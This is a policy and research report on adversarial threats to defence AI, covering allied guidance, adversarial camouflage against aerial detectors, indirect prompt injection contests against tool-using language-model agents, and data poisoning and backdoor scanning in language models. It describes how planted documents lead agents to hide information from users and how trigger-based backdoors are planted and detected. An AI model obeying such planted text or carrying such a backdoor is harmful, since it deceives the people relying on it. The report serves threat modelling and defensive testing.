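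The NCSC had already reached a similar view of prompt injection in December 2025. *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, published by ADS, the trade body for British aerospace and defence companies, reports that the agency disputed claims that anyone can "stop" the attack. The agency called systems built on language models "inherently confusable" and recommended reducing the risk and impact instead. If that is right, the intelligence assistant could never enter service if it had to resist every injection. A workable rule would set a tolerable rate of successful injections and limit what the assistant can do after one succeeds.

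NCSC's older guidance, *Machine learning principles*, does not specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and says that such systems probably need further precautions. JSP 936 includes reinforcement learning for command software and autonomous systems among its examples. Teams that build those systems have the same duties as other teams but less British guidance on how to meet them.

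The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* also advises developers to minimise an adversary's knowledge of a model. Secrecy can make attacks harder, but the vehicle detector's contractor has already lost some of that advantage by starting from a public network.

### The European Union's civil law and its military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding and names evasion attacks, but it does not cover armed forces. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or help to run a water supply, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their suppliers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. *prEN 18282*, a draft standard from the European standards body CEN, covers technical and organisational ways to counter such threats throughout a system's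 life.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators reasoned that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

An army that buys the vehicle detector therefore lacks several protections that a water company would have. The AI Act would not oblige the supplier to address a named list of attacks or to assess the product's conformity before sale, and a civil market authority could not use the Act to make the supplier correct or withdraw a dangerous product. A national defence ministry could put these protections into its own rules or contracts, but the Act does not require it to. Article 15 sets no acceptable attack success rate, so the water company would not have that protection either.

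The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the contractor also sells the detector to police forces, the Act covers the product, and Article 15 applies if the police use counts as high-risk. The company that makes the assistant's language model still has separate duties if it offers the model in Europe. For the most capable models, these include adversarial testing, but the tests concern large-scale risks to the public and might never include a planted report about a port.

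*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper from the European Defence Agency, offers advice in the area that the Act leaves to governments. The agency helps EU governments cooperate on military capabilities. The paper describes its approach as "food for thought", and no programme office has to follow it. Staff of the Italian and Romanian defence ministries and of Airbus, Thales and MBDA helped write it. They know how companies build such systems, but several work for firms that would have to comply with any rules that followed.

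The European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 01 Risk Analysis* opens its survey of security risks with adversarial attacks on deep learning, and warns that the vulnerability is especially dangerous in military applications. The white paper proposes an acquisition process and a list of properties for judging the risks of adding AI to a defence system, and gives an example of how to evaluate the remaining risk. It also discusses model deception and systems that must comply with both civilian and military rules.

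The white paper recommends a risk management framework for defence AI, a European repository of AI risks and a standard method for evaluating general-purpose AI in defence. These are proposals for future work, so European defence ministries probably did not yet share such tools in 2025. The white paper also recommends more runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates. Such checks could help against a paint pattern that an opponent devised after testing, unless the pattern also fooled the checking software.

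### NATO's principles and testing plans

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits the alliance and its members to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the reliability principle, NATO promises testing and assurance of a system's safety, security and robustness throughout its life, but only within its defined use cases. If a ministry defined a detector's use as finding trucks by daylight, it could keep that promise without testing the detector on trucks painted to fool it.

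Under another part of the strategy, members must "strive to protect" their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage by opponents. They should also develop security certification requirements, such as threat analysis frameworks and audits for "stress-testing". This is the closest either NATO strategy comes to requiring a test against attack, but it is weaker than the British directive, which makes the security analysis itself compulsory.

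NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) called the new passages on testing "much more detailed and directive" than the old ones, which is a fair description of the plans for test facilities. NATO plans to build up testing across the alliance, using centres affiliated with its innovation accelerator, DIANA, and to recommend a baseline of good practice in testing and certification.

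NATO's revised strategy, however, covers attacks in less detail than the original. Its section on adversarial interference discusses disinformation, international norms and strategic foresight. It does not mention manipulation of the allies' own models or repeat the original's call for stress-testing, though that call still applies because NATO lists both strategies as current. Neither strategy specifies a type of attack, a number of tests or a pass mark.

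The detail might come in a certification standard from the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO describes as the focal point of its efforts to govern AI responsibly. The board began work on the standard in February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In November 2024, almost a year after that, JSP 936 still described the standard as under development.

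### Australia's general guidance

Australia's 2024 policy for the responsible use of AI in government also excluded the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, though they could adopt parts of it voluntarily.

Australia's cyber agency has published guidance that a defence buyer could use. Its guidelines on secure AI development (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023), which British and American agencies led, mention both prompt injection and data poisoning in their definition of adversarial machine learning. Its later advice on AI supply chains (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) is intended to shape the questions and requirements that buyers put to suppliers. Organisations decide which measures to adopt based on their own assessment of the risks.

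The 2025 advice maps its risks to NIST's taxonomy where it can, so an Australian buyer and an American supplier can at least use the same names for attacks. That vocabulary is changing, and NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy on 9 November 2026 that is open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which can act through other software, as the intelligence assistant does.

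The table applies the four questions to the allied documents and, for comparison, to the civil law that excludes military systems.

| Instrument | Attack named | Test required | Pass mark | Who decides after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 (UK) | Misleading inputs and data poisoning | Demonstration outside intended conditions, with no attack method specified | Each team sets its own | Review at the appropriate level, after withdrawal from use |
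| NCSC 2026 paper (UK) | Seven classes | None | None | Not specified |
| NATO strategies | Interference, manipulation and sabotage in general | Testing within defined use cases | None | Not specified |
| European Defence Agency white paper and annex | Adversarial attacks | Advice only | None | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (civil systems only) | Poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks | Conformity assessment, with no attack test specified | "Appropriate" level | Market authorities can order correction or withdrawal |
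| Australian supply chain guidance | Risks mapped to NIST's taxonomy | None | None | Not specified |

### Using an ally's system

These differences matter when one country uses another's software. Suppose an American contractor sells the British Army the vehicle detector, which received a favourable assessment under section 1533 without an evasion test. JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. That officer, or a delegate, must establish that foreign-built AI meets British policy, which requires a security analysis covering misleading inputs. The American assessment would not be enough for that analysis, and the contractor might have to disclose more about the model.

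The duty is weaker when Britain shares its AI with a partner. The officer "should" then check, as far as possible, that the partner's use would be consistent with British policy. A common NATO certificate could save the allies from repeating each other's work, provided that it recorded which attacks the testers had tried and what access they had to the model. Without those details, every country that accepted the certificate could inherit a weakness in the detector that the first country had not tested for.

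## Deciding which attacks to plan for

Before testers can list on a certificate the attacks they tried, someone must decide which attacks are worth trying. The threat model should include that decision and an estimate of the resources each attack would take, because an opponent who can hide a truck behind a smoke screen has little reason to develop an attack on a neural network.

Most of the headings come from Vassilev and colleagues, who sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A programme office has to fill in the entries itself. A first attempt for the two invented systems might look like this.

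| Entry | Vehicle detector | Intelligence assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Truck crews of a hostile army, with patterns from a state laboratory | A foreign intelligence service |
| Goal | The detector draws no box around a truck | The summary leaves out one unit's movements and the analyst notices nothing |
| Knowledge | The public network the contractor started from, and the final weights if a drone has crashed | The commercial model, which anyone can use, but not the agency's own instructions to it |
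| Access | The truck's surface and the ground around it | One document among several that the model reads |
| Cost | Design work once, then paint or printed sheets for each truck | Practice on the commercial model, and the effort of getting a document collected |

Several of these entries are guesses. For the detector, the main doubts are whether a pattern designed on one network works on another, and whether it still works once it is printed, seen from a distance and exposed to weather. For the assistant, the doubt is how often a planted instruction works, since an opponent can clearly write a document that contains one.

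### Hiding vehicles from aerial cameras

The attacks of 2013 and 2014 altered image files directly, which a truck crew cannot do. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) traces how researchers later developed physical attacks. They found that some altered pictures still fooled a model after being printed and photographed again. They then designed adversarial patches, which are printed areas that disrupt a model's output wherever they appear in a scene. By 2020, they were designing patches to hide vehicles from aerial detectors.

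In their own experiment, Woo and Lee used real cars and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, including its weights. They computed the patterns, printed them on coated paper and placed them on or around three cars. The sheet for the roof measured roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres. They then filmed from about 40 metres up, the height of a ten-storey building, and from a drone at about 60 metres.

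They measured the detector's average confidence that a car was present, as a fraction of its confidence without the sheet. Sheets on the roof cut this to between 0.20 and 0.34 on a side street, and to between 0.21 and 0.75 in a car park. Whether the detector still marks a vehicle depends on the cut-off for drawing a box. If it normally scores a truck at 0.9 and draws a box at 0.5 or above, a ratio of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.18 and no box appears. A ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to about 0.68, so the detector still draws the box.

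In simulation, paper strips laid around a car worked better than a sheet on its roof. Outdoors, the sheet worked better, probably because the strips have to stay in a precise position relative to the car. A team that had tested only in simulation would have planned for the weaker attack.

The simulations also cast doubt on how much the optimised pattern itself contributes. Woo and Lee measured detection accuracy with mean average precision, a standard score that reflects both missed and false detections. It fell from 56 per cent on bare cars to 20 per cent with a random pattern on the roof and 6 per cent with the optimised one, so the random pattern alone produced nearly three-quarters of the full drop. Optimisation made more difference to the detector's confidence, which fell by 73 per cent with the optimised pattern and 29 per cent with the random one. The outdoor figures compare patched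 cars only with bare ones, so they don't separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the roof. The experiment also used only one detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) built their study around comparing every optimised decal with a control of the same size. They limited the patterns to colours that a particular printer could reproduce and to the flat panel available on a vehicle. Their attacker knew one detector and one segmentation model (which labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes), and could not be sure that the decal would work on other models.

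The optimised pattern raised the success rate over the control by as much as 60 percentage points on segmentation models, but by at most 2.6 points on the four detectors. The second figure is more relevant because the vehicle detector draws boxes.

Distance mattered a great deal even where the attack worked. Against the segmentation model that the attacker knew, with the camera looking almost straight down, simulated success fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. It fell to zero when the camera looked from more than 60 degrees off the vertical. The time of day made less difference. Shrestha and colleagues explain the effect of height with a simple ratio:

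ρ = R × g / s

- *R* is the number of cells across the pattern.
- *s* is the width of the decal in metres.
- *g* is the width of ground that one image pixel covers, in metres.
- ρ (rho) is the number of pattern cells that fall within one pixel.

If a 2-metre decal is 256 cells wide and each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, ρ is about 7. The camera averages about seven cells across the width of each pixel, so fine detail in the pattern disappears. The whole decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image.

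The earlier requirement for the vehicle detector specified 3,000 metres, nearly fifty times the greatest height in this simulation. The attack could still work at that height, because a long lens could also deliver 5.6 centimetres per pixel. If the drone's camera delivers only 20 centimetres per pixel, the same decal shrinks to ten pixels across, which leaves very little room for an adversarial pattern. A threat model for the detector should therefore state centimetres per pixel as well as altitude. It should also allow for patterns larger than a roof decal, since a crew can paint the whole truck.

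Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, from distances scaled to match the simulated heights. None of the 21 attempts within that range succeeded. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of 21 straight failures. The simulation had predicted a lower rate, 12.1 per cent, so the test was too small to contradict it. They add that the figure is no evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

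Other vehicle camouflage has been tested in conditions similarly unlike a battlefield. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes real-world tests on 1:24 scale model cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 per cent success with patterns projected onto model vehicles 18 centimetres long, but the sample was too small for the usual accuracy measure. Readers should therefore check the size of the vehicle tested when a supplier's evidence includes a "physical evaluation".

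### Attacks on drones that follow people

In the most complete outdoor experiment, *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked small off-the-shelf drones that follow a person at a set distance. The drone's software estimates distance from the size of the box it draws around the person. A patterned umbrella made that box shrink, and the drone flew closer to compensate.

When the attackers knew the tracking model, their full method succeeded in every trial, though for safety a person carried the drone by hand. They then flew three consumer drones whose software they had not seen, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro came within nine metres, close enough for a net gun, on six flights. The lighter DJI Neo crashed on six flights and the HoverAir on eight, although those two follow from only about two metres away.

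Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on the consumer drones. In trials on open models, the version that Xie and colleagues had refined to keep pulling a known drone closer transferred to other models less than a third as well as the simpler version. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a pattern that works very well on one model and one that works moderately well on several.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer in *VFACamou*, which tested clothing meant to hide people from drones. In simulation, a pattern designed against one detector hid the wearer from it 93 per cent of the time, and from seven other detectors between 40 and 96 per cent of the time. When they started from a different detector, success on the others ranged from 14 to 79 per cent, so the attacker's choice of practice model makes a large difference. They also printed a shirt and trousers,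 filmed a person wearing them outdoors from a drone, and reported that the effect held on several detectors. Their simulated camera viewed the wearer from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, a much flatter angle than a surveillance drone has from overhead.

### Planting instructions for an assistant that uses tools

An attack on the assistant does not have to be printed and does not depend on lighting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 language models working as agents.

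One of the 41 scenarios is close to the threat model above. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a planted message leads the assistant to mark a critical email as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A foreign service would usually lack this information.

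Even at a success rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker who tries many times may well succeed. If a service planted 200 different documents and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The documents would not really be independent, and a careless campaign might alert the agency. But in the contest, successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace as attempts went on, even against the more robust models.

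The success rate also depends on what the researchers count as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so the contest's 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a 27.1 per cent success rate for indirect injection in an earlier contest, but the difference between the two contests is not a reliable measure of how much models improved. The earlier contest's overall rate was 12.7 per cent, yet its 62,000 successes are only 3.4 per cent of its 1.8 million attempts, so that rate must be calculated from a smaller total. The comparison within the earlier contest is more useful. Text planted in outside material succeeded nearly five times as often as instructions typed by users, which is a reason to plan first for attacks hidden in the documents the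 intelligence assistant reads, and then for attacks by its users.

Keeping the model's identity secret would give the agency limited protection, because an opponent who has beaten one robust model may be able to use the same attacks on whichever model the agency bought. Dziemian and colleagues tried attacks that had beaten one model on others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones.

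Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that the human attacks from the contest now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used teams of AI agents as attackers. The agents proposed injections, received a score for each one and shared notes on what had worked. The strongest attackers succeeded against even the most robust models in the study, and every target's resistance fell markedly as the attackers became more capable. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted poorly, despite high scores on ordinary tests of ability.

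In each of their 100 scenarios, Kurakin and colleagues planted an instruction that asked for something harmless, such as a health-tracking entry while the agent was booking a tutor. A model may refuse a plainly malicious instruction because it detects the harm, yet still follow planted text that looks innocent. The scenarios test for that weakness alone. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so a complete product might resist these attacks better.

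An attacker can also train a model to write injections. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a language model for successful injections against GPT-5.6-Terra. The model's success rate within ten tries rose from 6.1 to 45.0 per cent. Without further training, the trained model's success rate within ten tries was only 7.3 per cent against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in that family. The researchers could not afford to train against Sol, which costs much more to query. A state intelligence service presumably could, so the cost entry for the assistant should assume a well-funded programme of training against it.

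The goal entry deserves as much care as the cost entry. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares the fixed goals in AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection test, with goals that are close to the user's own task but produce a wrong result. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Fixed goal, one try | Fixed goal, three tries | Wrong result near the task, one try | Wrong result near the task, three tries |
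|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 16.4 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 13.1 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 32.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 look equally safe on the fixed goals, but Sol fails about four times as often as Opus 5 on the nearby goals. A foreign intelligence service would probably want something from the right-hand columns, such as a summary that reports three ships in port when there were five. An agency that chose its assistant by the usual benchmark could therefore pick the wrong model for the threat it faces.

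An opponent might settle for making the assistant useless. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, reports that attackers compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 did comparatively well at 8.4 per cent, but the share of tasks it completed properly fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent under attack. Nobody will measure that loss if the threat model lists a false summary as the attacker's only goal.

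### The dispute over military relevance

Researchers who study the same physical attacks disagree about how much they matter. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier test of printed patches by Hartnett and others, who found the attack substantially harder from overhead than under previously studied conditions and suggested that the real threat may be lower than earlier work implied. Shrestha and colleagues count Woo and Lee's study as further evidence of a gap between simulation and reality. Woo and Lee accept the gap but conclude that aerial detectors are vulnerable in practice.

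The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Woo and Lee report the drop in the detector's confidence, while Shrestha and colleagues report the vehicles it misses. A detector can become much less confident and still mark the vehicle. Missed vehicles matter more to a commander, which favours the sceptics, at least for small decals.

The sceptics are also right that most strong results assume an attacker who knows the model. Xie and colleagues reply that anyone can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. That answer works well for consumer drones but less well for a military detector that is not sold to the public. An opponent would need a crashed drone or a leak, or would have to rely on the detector's resemblance to the public network it came from. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences against roof patches, tests two attackers because of this uncertainty. One knows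 nothing of the defence and relies on transfer, and the other has the defended model itself. The programme office could also test both and report both results, so that it would not have to decide which attacker is realistic.

In Woo and Lee's simulations, rain, fog, snow and changes of light weakened the detector more than the attack. These conditions reduced the roof patch's effect on confidence from 73 to 64 per cent, and the detector's accuracy on bare cars from 56 to 34 per cent.

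Perhaps the sceptics' best argument is that an adversary has cheaper options than attacking the network. Smoke blocks the view of the analyst as well as the detector. A decoy draws attention away from the real truck, and a jammer can cut the video link. None of these requires knowledge of the network. Woo and Lee's results with random sheets suggest that even a tarpaulin would have some of the effect of an adversarial pattern. An odd pattern might also catch the eye of an analyst watching the whole scene.

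The adversarial pattern is also cheap. Woo and Lee did their computing on a workstation with one consumer graphics card, and Xie and colleagues ordered their umbrellas from an online printing service. Armies already pay to paint their vehicles, so a pattern in standard colours would add little to the cost once designed. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents such patterns in fixed palettes close to existing camouflage, though it explicitly does not claim that they hide anything in the field. A painted pattern also lasts longer than smoke, which clears within minutes, and an analyst who relies on the detector's boxes may never look at a truck that has none.

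Evidence from a war would count for more than any of these experiments. Ukraine is an obvious place to look, because drones that follow targets by camera have already reached the war there. Xie and colleagues cite a 2024 Forbes article on Ukraine's target-seeking drones, which shows that there are systems to attack, but not that soldiers have attacked them this way. Confirming a case would be difficult, because an observer can't easily tell whether a crew painted its truck to fool a model or a pilot, and a successful attack leaves only a video in which the software failed to mark a truck.

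Published interest is easier to find. Yan and colleagues, most of them at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, say one reason for their work is to shield personnel from automatic detection in military scenarios. They steered their patterns towards jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. Their research is academic and doesn't show what the Chinese army intends to field. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes adversarial camouflage as both a potential capability for friendly forces and a threat. An assessor can reasonably assume that a capable opponent has read this literature.

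The objections about range, angle and printing do not apply to the intelligence assistant. An agency collects foreign documents, so an opponent can reach the model by writing something worth collecting. The remaining objection is that the opponent does not know the agency's instructions, filters and tools. This will lower the attack's success rate, but only a test on the agency's own system can establish by how much.

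On this evidence, every test plan for the assistant should include planted documents, with automated attackers whose goals are close to the analyst's real questions. The case for testing the detector against optimised patterns is weaker but still justifies a trial. The programme office would learn more from filming a few trucks with optimised patterns and a few with plain coverings of the same size, using the drone's actual camera at its working height, than from another simulation.

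### What existing guidance leaves to each team

The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), the white paper from the European Defence Agency, advises developers in its risk annex to "specify the adversarial threat model" as a measure against evasion and against attacks that extract information by querying a model. The annex does not repeat this advice for poisoning, describe what kind of attacker to assume, or list the minimum set of attacks that a team must try.

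The annex also defines evasion narrowly, as small changes that leave an input looking normal to a person, but most of the patterns in the physical experiments are large and conspicuous. A team that followed the definition closely could leave out the painted truck and still believe it had covered evasion.

The other documents leave similar gaps. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because the answer depends on the use. That is sensible for a voluntary taxonomy, but someone else then has to set the limit. Section 1512 lists threats without describing an attacker, and JSP 936 lets each British team decide which threats are reasonable.

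Two honest teams could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same vehicle detector only because one gave its testers the weights and the other did not. A required attacker profile would remove most of the teams' freedom to choose how they test. It could specify, for instance, a state laboratory with the weights and a month to work, and a second attacker with only the public network. A required minimum set of attacks would remove much of the remaining freedom.

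Even a good profile goes out of date, and intelligence analysts are the most likely to notice. An analyst might see photographs of enemy trucks with unfamiliar printed panels on their roofs, or find the same strange paragraph in a dozen collected documents. None of the AI rules and guidance described so far requires anyone to tell the engineers who write the test plan, or requires the engineers to change the plan once they know.

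## Buying models and data from suppliers

An opponent can attack a system before the armed forces buy it. The vehicle detector's weights come from a long chain of suppliers. People posted photographs on the web, someone collected and labelled them, and another organisation trained the public network before the contractor adapted it. A backdoor planted at any of these steps could reach the drone, but the army deals only with the contractor.

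### What a buyer can check

How much the army can check depends mainly on what the contractor hands over.

| The buyer receives | What it can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the supplier's servers | Accuracy, and resistance to attacks made through queries | Weights, training data, and any change to the model since the test |
| A copy of the weights | The same, plus white-box attacks, scans for backdoors, and whether the file is the one the supplier signed | Training data |
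| Weights, training data and training code | The same, plus a search of the data for poisoning and, for a small model, a repeat of the training | Poisoning that the search misses, and the data behind any earlier network |

A digital signature proves who sent a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model was sound when the supplier signed it. The supplier may not know whether it was. For example, the company that trained the intelligence assistant's language model collected much of the training text from the web, far more than its staff could read.

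### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Researchers mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to corrupt a language model, even as the training data grows (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier research usually assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That assumption was reassuring because larger models train on more text and would therefore take more poisoned documents to corrupt.

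They trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The backdoor was harmless. A model was supposed to produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

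The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share of its training text was:

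250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text, about twenty times their share of the largest model's, and the attack worked about equally well on both. If the attacker had needed to supply 0.1 per cent of the text, the figure in one earlier study, attacking the largest model would have taken roughly 155,000 documents.

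Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests of ability barely changed, so a buyer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the attack. This experiment is closer to the situation of a defence contractor, which might hire an outside firm to write or label a few thousand examples.

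None of this proves that anyone can poison a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not assess whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In another experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German faded slowly as training continued on clean text. They also don't know whether a more complex behaviour, such as leaving one unit out of an intelligence summary, would need more poisoned documents. Their largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they did not test image models like the vehicle detector.

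Buyers still have fairly strong reason to reject a supplier's claim that the size of its training set protects against poisoning. A state could easily place a few hundred documents on the public web, but the attack would work only if the developer collected them and didn't filter them out.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

An army that can't inspect the training data can look for backdoors in the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of doing this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results.

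The programme ran as a series of contests. Testers, led by NIST, prepared sets of models, planted backdoors in some and kept secret which ones. Research teams then submitted software that gave each model a suspicion score. The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the software rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

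Two approaches did best. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the tester has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison, but it performs much worse on large ones. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that would set off a backdoor if there were one. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two.

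One of the research teams, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, built a trigger-inversion tool for object detectors like the one on the drone. In tests on 594 models, about half of them backdoored, it classified 94 per cent correctly on average, compared with 61 per cent for methods adapted from simpler image models. It took a few hundred seconds per model, while some older scanners would have needed about 50 hours.

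The same team's scanner for language models, BAIT, looks for a fixed sentence that a backdoor makes the model produce. It tries each possible first token, follows the most probable continuation, and flags the model if the probabilities of the tokens that follow stay unusually high. BAIT scored 0.98 on 125 models and a perfect 1.00 in the official contest. It also worked on closed models through a supplier's interface, so a buyer may be able to use it without access to the weights.

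These figures are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. The contest's language-model backdoors used fixed phrases as both triggers and responses, and they worked more than 95 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, the testers ran the four best detectors on 12 language models whose backdoors were less reliable. All four had perfect scores in the contest, but their results on these models varied widely and at worst were roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in a similar follow-up on question-answering models most detectors did almost as well as before. But an opponent may accept an unreliable backdoor if the system will meet the trigger many times. A backdoor that made the intelligence assistant omit a unit's movements might also have no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

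Scanners can also raise false alarms. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often pick up accidental weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, that look much like planted ones. Suppose that one supplied model in a hundred has a backdoor, and that a scanner is right 94 per cent of the time on both clean and backdoored models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and about 59 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in seven would have a planted backdoor. The army would need a second check before it accused a contractor, though an accidental weakness that an opponent could exploit would also need fixing.

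Discarding a flagged model is safer than repairing it. Teams in the programme could make backdoors much less effective, and in one set of experiments on language-processing models the attack success rate fell from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. But Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

They are much more pessimistic about large language models than BAIT's perfect score would suggest. They call these models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them, since a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The two findings are compatible because BAIT succeeded on simple, known backdoors. An assessor should therefore treat a clean scan as evidence only against the kind of backdoor the scanner was built to find, and ask the supplier which kind that was.

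The report recommends combining several safeguards, including careful data sourcing, records of where a model came from, filters on a running system and continuous monitoring. It also recommends a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before critical use. IARPA paid for the work, so the findings come from the intelligence agencies' own research programme, but they don't bind any agency that buys a model.

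### Guidance on training data

The most complete official advice on sourcing data is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data.

The guidance advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, and protect data with cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The guidance also describes how an attacker can poison large public collections, for example by buying an expired web address that a collection still links to and putting new content there. If the collection's curator had published a hash for each item, anyone who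 downloaded the item later could detect the change.

Hashes would have helped less against the attack that Souly and colleagues tested. If the poisoned documents are already on the web when the curator first collects them, their hashes will match. The guidance is voluntary, so a contractor has to follow it only if its contract requires it.

### What section 1513 will require

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to turn such advice into contract requirements. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) gives the text, which begins with a security framework and ends with a change to the procurement rules.

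1. *The framework.* The defence secretary must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires. It applies to the whole product, including source code, weights, training data and the software used to evaluate the model.
2. *The risks.* The framework must cover supply chain risks, with data poisoning as a named example, as well as adversarial tampering, theft, accidental exposure and insiders. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.
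3. *The level of security.* Requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The most capable AI systems come first, and the strictest level must give protection similar to that of national security systems.
4. *The starting point.* The Pentagon must build on existing documents where it can, including NIST's security publications and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive information.
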